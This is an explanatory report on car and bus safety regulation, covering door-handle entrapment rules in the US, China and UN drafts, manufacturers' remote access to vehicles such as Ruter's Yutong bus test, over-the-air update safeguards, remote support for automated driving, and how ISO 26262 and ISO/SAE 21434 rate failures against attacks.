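The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into an estimated 174,290 Tesla Model Y cars in September 2025, after reports that outside door handles had stopped working and left children trapped inside. NHTSA focused on the outside handles because the doors can't be opened manually from outside, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces US Auto Safety Investigation Over Door Handles* (2025). A small child in the back seat can't be expected to use an inside lever. That October, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about more complaints, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Owner Complaints Rise in US Door-Handle Defect Probe*. The investigation was still open in August 2026, when Wiredesk's *US safety regulators probe Tesla Model Y door handle entrapment reports* (2026) presented it as new.

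The owner of a 2022 Tesla Model 3 asked NHTSA to investigate after a head-on collision and fire. The electric door controls had failed, and the owner could not find the manual release and had to get out through a rear window. NHTSA refused the request in July 2026 after a review covering about 179,000 cars. Kovac (2026) explains in *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink of car safety rules* that US rules cover locks, latches and hinges, but not where a manual release must be or how clearly the manufacturer must label it. A car with a hidden release lever can therefore comply with the rules.

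NHTSA granted a separate petition for a new rule requiring a "robust and obvious door egress system" in all new cars, but this only starts the rulemaking process. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety does not expect manufacturers to have to comply before 2030, and Peter Kurdock of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety told Kovac that other vehicle safety rules have taken up to 15 years. A House committee advanced a bill in May 2026 that would force NHTSA to require accessible mechanical releases, but neither chamber had passed it by late July. Tesla has been working on a handle that combines the electronic and manual releases, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA investigating Tesla Model 3 door releases following complaints*.

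China's regulator treated the same problem as grounds for a recall. In August 2026 Tesla recalled 2,975,910 cars there, including 973,156 locally built Model 3s and 1,956,713 Model Ys, by Wiredesk's figures. XPeng recalled about 264,000 more, and Xiaomi and Leapmotor were also involved. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*, calls Tesla's the largest car recall in China's history and attributes it to doors that may be difficult to open after a crash. NHTSA, judging one model year of the Model 3, had thought roughly the same problem better suited to a future rule.

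China already had a new rule on the way. Monika (2026), in *China issues mandatory safety standard for automotive door handles*, sets out the requirements of the standard, GB 48001-2026. Every side door must have a mechanical release outside that works without tools after a crash test, and the handle must withstand a pull of 500 newtons, about the weight of a 50-kilogram person. Every door must also have its own mechanical release inside, in plain view, with permanent markings. The dates are staggered:

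| Cars | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| New models applying for approval | 1 January 2027, except the rules on hand space around the handle |
| The same new models, all requirements | 1 January 2028 |
| Models approved earlier | 1 January 2029 |

Cars already on the road will keep their present handles unless a recall reaches them.

### The UN draft

UN Regulation No. 11 (R11), on door latches, was traditionally meant to keep doors shut in a crash so that occupants are not thrown out. Its drafters now want it to also cover evacuation after the crash. The UN working party on passive safety set up a task force for this in December 2025, with Germany as chair and South Korea as vice-chair. The task force is also revising Global Technical Regulation No. 1 (GTR 1), the matching text for countries such as the US that do not use UN type approval.

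GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R11* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal that gives manufacturers more freedom than the Chinese standard does. Doors with powered releases would still have to open after 60 minutes without power, but manufacturers could use a mechanical release, a second power supply or another fail-safe system. The controls would also have to be "intuitive", a word the task force was still discussing in June.

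In the test, engineers disconnect the main power supply, wait an hour and try the doors. The September draft of GTR 1 requires the doors to open within 80 minutes of the disconnection, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *GTR 1* (2026). This is a good check for a flat battery, but it is less realistic for a crash that bends the door, cuts the backup wiring or starts a fire. In a fire, it matters more that the doors open in the first minute than that they still open an hour later.

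The planned safety case could cover some of that gap. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the task force agreed on a sentence about the safety case for both R11 and GTR 1 at a meeting on 18 September 2026. A manufacturer could use the document to show, for example, that no single broken wire disables both the normal release and the backup. Its effect will depend on who has to read it, and under self-certification there may be no required reader outside the company.

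The task force planned to submit its drafts of R11 and GTR 1 to the working party's December 2026 session, along with a rule that front electric windows must keep working for at least two minutes in water. These are still proposals, and carmakers' associations were only asked for transitional dates this autumn.

### Letting people out without letting thieves in

Locking conflicts with escape much less at the inside door handle than at the outside one. Anyone in the car can use a mechanical release inside, but a thief has to break a window to reach it. A thief who has broken the window can already take a bag from the seat, and the immobiliser still prevents the car from starting, so an obvious inside lever reduces security very little.

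The exception is full locking, often called deadlocking, which disables the inside handles so that a thief who reaches through a broken window can't open the door. It also traps anyone left in the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the September draft of R11 would allow full locking only when the car's main control switch is off and other conditions are met. The GTR 1 draft adds an alarm or audible warning, which helps an adult who is awake but not a baby. Sensors that detect an occupant could block full locking, though they would have to recognise a sleeping child under a blanket.

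An outside door handle that works for a rescuer also works for a thief. The UN's draft test resolves this by requiring the outside handle to work after power loss only if the door is unlocked, while the door must always open from the inside. Whether rescuers can get in then depends on the state of the lock when the power failed. If the lock fails closed (stays locked), they have to break the glass, but a lock that fails open (unlocks) also lets in a thief who can cut the power.

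| Design | People inside, without power | Rescuers, without power | Cost in security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric button and separate manual lever | Can leave if they know about the lever | Must break a window if the outside handle is electric | Very little |
| Single inside handle with a mechanical link | Can leave in the usual way | Can enter only if the door is unlocked and the outside handle works | A thief can use it after breaking a window |
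| Electric latch with backup battery | Can leave while the backup survives | Can enter if the door is unlocked and the backup survives | Very little |
| Automatic unlocking after a crash, with mechanical handles | Can leave in the usual way | Can enter if the car unlocked in time | A false trigger opens the car |
| Full locking | Cannot leave by the doors | Must break a window | Lowest risk of theft |

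The best combination is probably a mechanical handle on both sides, with a lock that releases automatically after a serious crash. Thieves gain almost nothing from a car that unlocks only when it is wrecked. The crash signal needs the same protection as any other unlock command, and the car must act on it before losing power. Defining a crash is harder. The task force planned to borrow the trigger from R100, the UN regulation on electric vehicle safety, but GlobalAutoRegs' *Emergency Door Opening* (2026) records a concern that R100's definition might be too narrow.

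If a child is locked in a parked car with a flat battery, a parent with the key can still open the door through a physical keyhole, which needs no electricity. A passing stranger could not. Automatic unlocking would not help, because it is triggered by a crash. Thieves can pick or force a keyhole, but if the car has a good immobiliser, they can get inside without being able to drive it away.

### Passengers without a driver

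Passengers in a driverless taxi may never have been in that model before, and there is no driver to explain how the doors work, so having one obvious handle matters more than in a private car. But passengers may also want the doors to stay locked if somebody outside is threatening them, and a door that opens at any time could let them step into moving traffic. A workable design might have an inside handle that always works mechanically, warn the passenger, and stop the car as soon as someone pulls the handle.

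The August drafts of R11 include provisions for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs lists, among the September meeting's business, confirmation that requirements apply only to first-row seats. This may refer to the window rules, which concern front windows. If it also covered the door rules, those rules would not apply to the seats where most driverless taxi passengers sit.

Rescue from outside is also harder with a driverless car. In a private car, the driver often has the key and may be able to open the doors. If a driverless car crashes and its passenger is unconscious, either the car or a remote operator must unlock the doors. The remote operator needs a working radio link and a car with power, and the crash can disable either. Firefighters then need a release they can operate without the company's help, or they must break the glass.

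## What if the manufacturer or operator can stop a vehicle remotely?

Many manufacturers can send new software to a vehicle years after selling it, and some manufacturers and fleet operators may also be able to stop it from moving. They have good reasons to want this access. Authorities and operators in Norway, Denmark and Britain know of no case of a manufacturer using it to sabotage buses. The worry is that one company, or whoever controls its servers, could affect hundreds or thousands of vehicles at once.

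### Why the access exists

Remote access saves trips to the workshop. If a bus battery is losing capacity, the manufacturer can read its data over the mobile network and tell the operator which part to order. Manufacturers can also deliver security fixes sooner, as Tesla did wirelessly for the Model S in 2016. Operators of driverless cars need a link to help a car that is stuck. If an ADS turns out to have a dangerous fault, somebody must be able to switch it off in every car that uses it, without waiting for owners to respond to a letter.

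The manufacturer has the keys that make vehicles accept its messages as genuine, so unlike an intruder, it doesn't have to find a flaw and get past the gateway. It can also send a single instruction to every vehicle of a model. The company could misuse this access, and so could an employee, a government that gives the company orders, or someone who breaks into its servers, as the attack on the alarm firm Delta suggested.

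### Two buses inside a mountain

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The Hungarian bus website magyarbusz.info (2026) identifies them as a Yutong IC12E and a VDL Citea. Ruter tested them in a disused mine west of Oslo, according to the Danish newspaper report *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (Hemmer-Hansen, 2026). The rock blocked outside radio signals.

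The operator Ruter tested electric buses to find out whether they could spy on people and whether the supplier could interfere with them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the cameras cannot transmit pictures because they have no internet connection. But the supplier Yutong has direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. The connection uses a Romanian SIM card and reaches the control system for the battery and power supply. Ruter concludes that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable.

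The VDL bus cannot receive over-the-air updates, so Ruter found it "not that interesting". The lack of remote updates prevents one form of misuse, but it also means that someone must go to the bus for every security repair.

Ruter observed the connection and inferred what Yutong could do with it, but its account doesn't describe any command that stopped the bus. The inference is reasonable, because a company that can change the software controlling an electric bus's power supply can presumably write software that cuts the power. A demonstration would have shown whether a stop command works while the bus is moving, how abruptly the bus slows, and whether the driver can restart it. These details affect whether a shutdown is a nuisance, as when a bus won't start in the depot, or a danger, as when it loses power on a level crossing.

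Press accounts often dropped Ruter's qualification "in theory". The Associated Press's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) opens by saying the test showed the manufacturer could turn the buses off, and gives the qualification further down. *Vehicles with OTA Capabilities* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS, says Ruter concluded that Yutong could disable the buses "at will".

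Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, summarized the findings very differently. It told the Associated Press that the Norwegian advisers who presented them had shown that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. The two versions are compatible if "control" means driving. Ruter also says nobody can operate the buses remotely.

The experts found vulnerabilities in a Chinese software update platform whose customers include Yutong, a finding that deserved more attention than it received. The provider has since fixed the vulnerabilities, but Ruter doesn't say whether an outsider could have used them to send software to buses. If an outsider could have, the buses would have been at risk even if Yutong itself meant no harm.

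### Yutong's reply

Yutong called remote control of its buses "technically impossible". According to electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway*, the company said nobody could manipulate steering, braking or acceleration through the software, because the bus's modem unit has no physical link to those systems. It also said that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort functions, user interfaces and diagnostic software.

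Much of this does not contradict Ruter, which never claimed that Yutong could steer or brake the bus. But Yutong denies any link to propulsion, whereas Ruter found access to the battery and power supply controls. Both accounts could be true if the modem has no direct wire to the motor but can reach the battery's ECU through another computer. An independent engineer could probably settle the matter by examining a bus and its wiring diagram.

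The operator's approval protects the bus only if the bus enforces it. If the approval is just a setting on Yutong's server, Yutong could skip it, and so could anyone who broke into the server.

### What Ruter and others did next

The Yutong bus is fairly easy to isolate, because its systems are not closely integrated and only one route leads from outside to its critical functions. Ruter is developing locally controlled firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, so it can inspect updates before they reach the bus. It is also tightening its purchasing requirements. It wants to act before the next generation of buses arrives, because their more integrated electronics will be harder to isolate.

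Britain's inquiry, which ended in January 2026, agreed that remotely disabling the buses was technically possible but found no evidence of sabotage, according to RSIS. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that tracks parliamentary papers, summarises a government letter from June which says that about 600 of England's 30,000 buses are Yutongs and that their updates are installed in workshops, not remotely. Yutong and its British dealer give the same account in routeone's *Yutong and Pelican respond to electric vehicle cybersecurity reports* (2025). The inquiry and the letter may both be right, because a bus that is updated in a workshop can still have a mobile connection. Singapore also requires authorised staff to update buses on site, with a cable.

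Movia has 469 Chinese-built buses on its routes, 262 of them from Yutong. In September 2026 it released an assessment by the consultancy EY, which found no documented reason to treat Chinese buses as a greater cyber security risk. EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* notes that EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any buses. Such a review can show that a company has sensible procedures on paper, but a company that intended to misuse its access would give the same answers. Movia still plans to seek clearer contract terms on remote access and updates. It estimates that choosing European buses instead would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year.

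Norway's transport ministry considers the problem wider than Yutong. In its consultation paper *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), Samferdselsdepartementet says that supplier access can create vulnerabilities in all modern buses, regardless of where they come from or whether they are electric. It thinks Chinese actors are unlikely to attack their own country's vehicle brands directly. It is more concerned about concentration, because without new measures about 60% of Norway's buses could come from countries outside its security partnerships by 2033. Norway would need buses to evacuate civilians and move soldiers in a crisis.

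The ministry therefore wants a substantial share of buses to come from partner countries and proposes security exemptions from the zero-emission rule for city buses, but it has not proposed a ban. It does not yet know enough to judge technical protections, so it has ordered a study of them (Samferdselsdepartementet, *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18*, 2026).

Buying buses from several suppliers reduces the risk of losing the whole fleet at once more than it reduces the average loss. Suppose each supplier has a 1% chance per year of an incident that stops all its buses. An operator with one supplier has a 1% chance per year of losing its whole fleet. With five equal suppliers, the expected loss is still 1% of the fleet and the chance of losing some buses rises to about 5%, but losing all of them at once becomes extremely unlikely. This last result requires the suppliers to fail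 independently, and an update platform shared by several manufacturers would undermine that independence.

### The same question about private cars

In September 2026 the Australian television programme *Four Corners* showed researchers interfering with a BYD Shark 6, a Chinese pickup. Fortify Labs, the security firm that did the work, explains in *BYD Shark 6* (2026) that its task was to simulate a manufacturer's remote access and show how someone could abuse it, not to break in. BYD objected that the "hacker" had tapped into the car's wiring, according to Carscoops' *BYD Says ‘Hacker’ Tapped Into Shark 6 Wiring* (2026).

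That would be a good objection to a claim that strangers can break into the car remotely, but it is weaker against a simulation that starts with access already in place. A simulation cannot establish whether BYD's real connection reaches everything that the researchers' substitute reached, which is the question that matters.

BYD promised to repair an infotainment flaw with an over-the-air update (Zurvas, *BYD Australia Answers Four Corners Shark 6 Hacking Claims*, 2026). The repair will use the kind of access that the Four Corners programme warned about. In November, 14 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission to assess whether BYD vehicles pose a security threat (Gasgoo, *European Parliament Members Call for Assessment of BYD Vehicle Security Risks*, 2026). The United States already restricts Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles.

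### How a safe update works

A careful over-the-air update goes through several checks:

1. The manufacturer signs the new software. The vehicle verifies the signature and refuses anything older than what it already has.
2. The vehicle compares its own ECUs and software versions with those the update was written for. New brake software might expect a message from the camera's ECU that the old camera software doesn't send.
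3. The vehicle waits for a safe state. For brake or steering software, that means being parked with enough battery charge to finish, and it must not move off until the installation is complete.
4. The ECU writes the new software into spare memory and keeps the old version. It then restarts and tests itself, and returns to the old version if the test fails.
5. The vehicle reports the result, so the manufacturer can stop sending an update that is failing.

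UN R156, the UN regulation on software updates, requires a manufacturer to have a certificate for its update management system, which covers how it records software versions, identifies suitable vehicles, assesses effects on safety and protects updates from tampering. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing such an update while driving could be unsafe, the manufacturer must ensure that nobody can drive the vehicle during installation.

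The regulation also provides for identification numbers, called RXSWINs, that link a vehicle's software to a particular approval, such as the one for its brakes. Inspectors can use this number to check whether the vehicle runs approved software. Some vehicles don't store the number. In November 2026, Japan proposed that inspectors should be able to read the software versions in these vehicles and match them to the number, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

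These rules protect well against botched updates and outside tampering, but they hardly restrain the manufacturer, which holds the signing key and decides which vehicles get which software. R156 requires the manufacturer to inform the user before an update, but not to ask permission. An operator that wants a veto needs a bus that installs software only if the operator has also signed it.

### Should an operator hold updates back?

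Delaying updates gives Ruter time to inspect them, but it also postpones security fixes. The wait can increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw that the update fixes.

Suppose a harmful update and an attack through an unrepaired flaw would do equal damage. Holding an update for inspection is then worthwhile if:

chance the update is harmful × chance inspection catches it > daily chance of attack through the flaw × days of delay

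If inspection takes 14 days and catches one harmful update in five, it is worth the delay only when the update is more than 70 times as likely to be harmful as the flaw it fixes is to be exploited on any given day. If the operator instead tries the update on a few buses for two days and catches half of the harmful updates, the ratio falls to four. Nobody knows these probabilities, but the comparison supports short checks, with a faster route for urgent repairs.

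Neither inspecting updates nor testing them on a few buses is reliable against deliberate sabotage. An inspector who sees only machine code can miss a well-hidden function, and a trial won't reveal an instruction set to run on a later date. Blocking direct stop commands at a firewall doesn't delay repairs as these checks do, but it doesn't protect against a stop function hidden in an update.

### Four kinds of remote support

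Driverless vehicles depend on remote staff for more than updates, but the UN's new rules on automated driving systems (ADS) are vague about what those staff do. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems*, the draft rules used "remote" 19 times but defined only remote termination. In October 2026 the UK proposed four categories of remote support (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The table lists them and adds the likely consequences of a lost link or misuse.

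| Kind of support | What it involves | If the link is lost | If someone misuses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote termination | Disabling ADS features until someone lifts the order | A faulty ADS may keep driving | One order could strand a fleet |
| Remote fleet management | Observing vehicles without driving them | Staff may miss a crash or a trapped passenger | An intruder could track vehicles and passengers |
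| Remote assistance | Giving the ADS information while it keeps driving | A car that needs an answer waits or stops | False information could send the car the wrong way |
| Remote driving | Performing the driving task from elsewhere | The car loses its driver and must stop itself | An intruder could drive the car |

Remote termination requires a difficult choice about what a car should do when it loses contact. If it stops, anyone who can jam its radio link can strand it, but if it keeps driving, an order to switch off a dangerous ADS may never arrive. A sensible compromise might be to let the car finish its trip but not start another until it regains contact.

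The order should also trigger a controlled stop in a mitigated risk condition and never simply cut the power. Another UK paper from the same meeting lists remote termination among the reasons for such a stop and raises open questions about what must happen afterwards.

Operators could limit how many cars the system can order to stop each minute. At 20 cars a minute, an intruder would need 50 minutes to stop 1,000 cars, and staff might notice in time. The limit would slow a genuine emergency stop just as much, so the system could allow faster orders when two people approve them.

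Remote assistance is safer than remote driving because the ADS can still reject an instruction that would cause a collision. Under EU rules for driverless vehicles, the remote operator may not drive the vehicle, and the ADS must keep performing the driving task, according to the French transport directorate DGITM (2024).

Robotaxis can get stuck in the street when remote assistance is slow. In August 2023, several cars from Cruise, a US company that has since closed its robotaxi service, stopped in a San Francisco street. Cruise blamed a large event that had overloaded the mobile network. During a power cut in the same city in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked some junctions where the traffic lights had failed. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that some had sent requests for confirmation to remote staff, and a surge in these requests had created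 a backlog. No attacker was involved in either case, but someone who wanted to block streets could try to cause the same kind of overload.

Better data may come slowly. UN R185 includes reporting of situations in which an ADS needed remote help, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group agreed to offer no guidance on how to report them. Companies could therefore count quite different things.

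Remote driving depends most on the communications link between the car and the remote driver. At 50 km/h, a quarter-second video delay puts the car about 3.5 metres ahead of where the remote driver sees it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an ergonomics expert warned the UN working party in 2021 against assuming that remote handling is a viable backup when an automated driving system has problems. *Intelligent transport systems remote support for low speed automated driving systems*, a BSI standard for low-speed automated shuttles, allows remote driving only under very limited conditions.

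In Britain, the Law Commission (2023), which advises the government on law reform, proposed first banning remote driving without an exemption, then licensing the companies that do it. It also advised against allowing remote driving from abroad for now, because British courts would struggle to hold a driver in another country to account.

### Extending the UN security rules to operators

UN R155 requires manufacturers to manage risks from their suppliers. That requirement does not cover a robotaxi company that buys its cars, because the company is a customer, even though its staff may be able to send those cars instructions. The UK first pointed out this gap in September 2025, in a proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2025).

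The UK's fuller presentation in April 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026) summarises, gives the example of an operator whose systems send unauthorised requests to vehicles during a cyber attack. The UK wants manufacturers to identify such risks and tell operators what minimum security their workstations need. It would do this by adding threats and countermeasures to the tables in an annex of R155.

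Telling operators the minimum security requirements does not oblige them to comply, so a national licence for operators would probably still be necessary. A car could also reject implausible commands, such as one to stop in a tunnel, whoever sends them.

The UN group on cyber security decided in June that the proposal needed further development and did not discuss it at the September meeting. If adopted, it would help manufacturers protect vehicles from a compromised operator, but Ruter, an operator, is trying to protect its buses from a manufacturer.

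## How do engineers weigh an attack against an ordinary failure?

Engineers analyse ordinary failures and attacks separately, on different scales. They can set a limit on how often a failure may happen per hour of driving, while for an attack they estimate how hard it would be to carry out. Unwanted hard braking at speed needs both analyses, since either a broken part or a forged message can cause it.

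### Rating the breakdown

Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, engineers rate a hazard by severity, exposure and controllability, as described in *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure is how often drivers are in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, up to E4 for almost every drive. Controllability runs from C0 to C3, where C3 means that fewer than 90% of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm.

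Suppose a car at 110 km/h brakes hard for no reason, with a lorry close behind. The crash could kill someone, so severity is S3. Drivers have traffic behind them at speed on almost every trip, so exposure is E4. The lorry driver gets no warning and may not be able to stop in time, so controllability is C3.

These ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. The standard uses a lookup table, but for ratings of 1 and above it amounts to adding up the numbers:

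severity + exposure + controllability = 3 + 4 + 3 = 10

A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means ASIL C, 8 means ASIL B and 7 means ASIL A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. If the engineers thought that 90% of following drivers could avoid the crash, they would choose C2 and get ASIL C.

Exposure concerns the traffic, not how often the part breaks. Engineers apply the failure rate afterwards, as a target. According to the chipmaker Texas Instruments (2020), the target is at most 10 failures per billion hours (10⁻⁸ per hour) for ASIL D and ten times that for ASIL B and C. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains that the current version of the standard defines this figure as an average over the system's operational lifetime. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts, allowing for self-tests and backups. Infineon,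 another chipmaker, notes that engineers may instead assess each possible cause of the hazard separately.

The target covers only random hardware failures. Software doesn't wear out, so for programming mistakes the standard requires more thorough development as the ASIL rises. At lower levels it recommends injecting faults when testing software units, and at ASIL D it highly recommends this. The extra work costs money, so manufacturers have an incentive to arrive at low ratings, as Khastgir and colleagues point out.

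### Rating the attack

ISO/SAE 21434, the vehicle security standard, uses a method called threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA). The team first lists what needs protection, such as the authenticity of braking requests. It then works out what harm could follow if that protection failed, and what routes an attacker could take to cause it. It rates the impact of the harm and the feasibility of each route, combines the ratings into a risk value from 1 to 5, and decides whether to reduce, avoid, share or accept the risk.

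Engineers rate the impact of an attack as negligible, moderate, major or severe, with separate ratings for safety, finances, operation and privacy. *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022) notes that the safety scale follows the severity classes of ISO 26262. A braking problem that could kill someone is therefore severe whether an attack or an ordinary failure causes it.

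The exposure rating is harder to apply to attacks. Suppose a fault is dangerous only on ice, which most drivers meet a few times a year. Its ratings of S3, E2 and C3 add up to 8, which gives only ASIL B. But an attacker can wait for ice, so a low ASIL that depends on a rare situation is a poor reason to treat an attack as unimportant.

For feasibility, the standard gives examples of methods but leaves the choice to the user. The most detailed example adds up points for five factors. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the values:

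| Factor | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Time needed | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Opportunity for access | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, made to order 7, several kinds made to order 9 |

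More points mean a harder attack. A total of 13 or less means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) uses the same boundaries but gives 10 points rather than 17 to an attack that takes up to six months.

If several attack routes lead to the same harm, the team normally uses the rating of the easiest one. For ordinary failures, safety engineers add up the failure rates, since every part that can fail contributes to the total. Making one brake component more reliable therefore always lowers the total a little, but making a difficult attack harder does not change the rating while an easier one remains open.

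### When an attack becomes public

Suppose a car has a flaw that lets someone trigger hard braking. The first person to exploit it is an expert who needs several months, confidential information and specialised equipment. Later somebody publishes the method, and later still somebody sells a ready-made tool, while the car itself stays the same.

| | First attacker | After publication | After the tool goes on sale |
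| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time needed | 17 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Opportunity for access | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 38 | 18 | 7 |
| Feasibility | Very low | Medium | High |
| Risk value, for severe impact | 2 | 4 | 5 |

Scoring six months as 10 points would reduce the first total to 31, which still means very low feasibility. The risk values come from the standard's example matrix. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) gives that matrix's value for the highest impact with high feasibility as 5. If the team had rated the impact one step lower, as major, the values would be 1, 3 and 4, according to the matrix in *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (2026).

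An attack's feasibility rating is a judgement about what people can do at a given time, so it can go out of date overnight if someone publishes an article about the attack. A hardware failure rate doesn't jump in this way, because an article about a brake valve doesn't make the valve more likely to stick.

Breier and Hou found the same effect with published laboratory techniques. One technique could receive any of the four feasibility ratings. It scored 27 points, very low feasibility, for the first attacker, and 11, 15 or 21 for someone following the published method, depending on how freely that person could access the hardware.

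The standard's simpler example methods avoid this instability by leaving out most of the evidence. One rates feasibility only by the type of access, and always rates an attack "very low" if the attacker must touch the hardware. Another uses a formula from general computer security, where a physical attack can score at most 0.91 and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low. Both methods therefore give the same rating to physical attacks on a well-protected chip and an unprotected one.

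Breier and Hou recommend rating how feasible an attack is for people who will copy it, because methods spread during a car's long service life. This is sensible, but it makes the score less useful for setting priorities, because they rated all four techniques they examined as highly feasible when they assumed copying and unlimited access.

Engineers therefore also consider how bad the harm would be and whether the attack extends beyond one car or defeats a protection that others depend on. If the impact is major or severe and the attack does either of these, they require test results from hardware like that in production. Until those results arrive, they must not assume that the hardware resists attack.

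An ASIL D certificate does not show that a chip can resist attack, because it covers how the chip copes with accidental faults, not faults that an attacker aims at its weak points. Breier and Hou cite research in which chips certified to that level were susceptible to deliberately induced faults.

### Four failures a year, or thousands in a minute

A target of 10⁻⁸ per hour sounds like never, but it is not quite never for a large fleet. If one million cars each drive an hour a day and just meet the target:

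1,000,000 × 365 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 3.7 failures a year

These failures would happen at different times and places. If they are independent, two would happen on the same day only about once in 55 years. Each could still kill someone, but ambulances could reach the scene, and investigators could examine one car while the rest of the fleet stayed in use.

Unlike random hardware failures, an attack can affect many cars at once. If each car is driven for an hour a day, an average of about 42,000 of the million cars are moving at any moment, with more in the rush hour. An attack that made them all brake at once would cause as many unwanted stops as the permitted hardware failures would in more than 11,000 years. To keep the average rate of unwanted stops just as low, the manufacturer would have to show that such an attack happens less than once in 11,000 years, and no evidence could support that figure.

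An attack that makes many cars fail at once is the worst case, and most of the attacks that researchers have demonstrated on cars are far less severe. An attack that needs a laptop in the car, for example, affects one car at a time. Simultaneous failures can also happen without an attacker. A bad batch of chips can fail within a few months, and a software bug tied to a certain date can appear in every car on the same morning. Safety engineers look for such common causes, but an attacker can also look for them and choose when to trigger the failure.

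The TARA impact scale has no level for attacks that affect many cars at once. An attack that could kill the driver of one car already gets the highest safety rating, "Severe", so an attack on 42,000 cars gets the same rating. A team that follows the tables exactly could give equal priority to a flaw that affects one car and a flaw that affects them all. The team should separately record how many vehicles an attacker could reach, and treat a large number as a reason for stronger protection.

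Design can also reduce the number of cars an attack affects. Giving each car its own keys leaves the attack on the first car just as feasible, but it protects the others, which may do more for the public than making the first attack somewhat harder.

### Do crash statistics help?

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in "Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans..." (November 2026). The analysis is the company's own, and the result depends on how well Waymo matched the human drivers to the same kinds of road. Even so, a difference that large over that distance is strong evidence that the cars handle everyday traffic well.

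The same record is too short to test the hardware target. At an assumed average of 25 miles per hour, 270 million miles is about 10.8 million hours. At the ASIL D limit, one would expect about 0.1 failures in that time. Even if not a single hardware fault had caused unwanted braking, the upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence, would be:

3 ÷ 10,800,000 ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is 28 times the target. Manufacturers therefore have to rely on calculation and on tests of individual parts.

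Driving more miles would not help engineers judge how well a car resists deliberate attack, because driving tests that resistance only if a capable attacker is trying to defeat it. The driving record also reflects the software that was running at the time, and the next update may introduce a flaw.

An average also leaves out events that have not happened yet. Suppose human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over a certain distance and the robotaxis have 180. A single attack that caused another 820 would cancel the benefit, and engineers could not have predicted it from the earlier statistics.

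Regulators are also studying signs of danger that appear before a crash. A European Commission paper from October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, tested such indicators on driving records that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Indicators like this can provide data for a safety case long before there are enough crashes to count. They help less with attacks, because an attack prepared in secret may cause no near-crashes beforehand. Manufacturers could count rejected messages, unexplained ECU restarts and cars still waiting for a security fix, although low counts may only mean that nobody has tried an attack yet.

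### Joining the analyses in one safety case

Engineers cannot add a failure rate to a TARA risk value, because the rate measures how often a failure happens, while the risk value is only a rank. A risk of 4 is not twice a risk of 2. The safety case therefore has to keep a separate argument for each cause of the hazard and show that each argument is good enough.

For unwanted braking, the shared claim might be that needless hard braking does not happen often enough in single cars, or in enough cars at once, to create an unreasonable risk. A separate argument about each cause, including the misjudged scenes that SOTIF deals with, would support this claim.

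| Cause | Main evidence | What should reopen the argument |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware fault | Calculated failure rate, tests with disabled or damaged parts | More faulty parts returned than predicted |
| Misjudged scene | Simulation, track tests, driving data | A new kind of false detection, or use on different roads |
| Attack | TARA, attempts by hired specialists, evidence about keys and updates | A published attack, a new tool or a new remote connection |

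The safety and security arguments also depend on each other, and conflicts between their assumptions are easy to miss. For example, the safety team may assume that two braking channels never fail together, while the security team knows that both run the same software. Or the security team may count on the driver to override a false command when the safety team is designing a version without pedals. Each assumption needs a named owner and a check by the other team.

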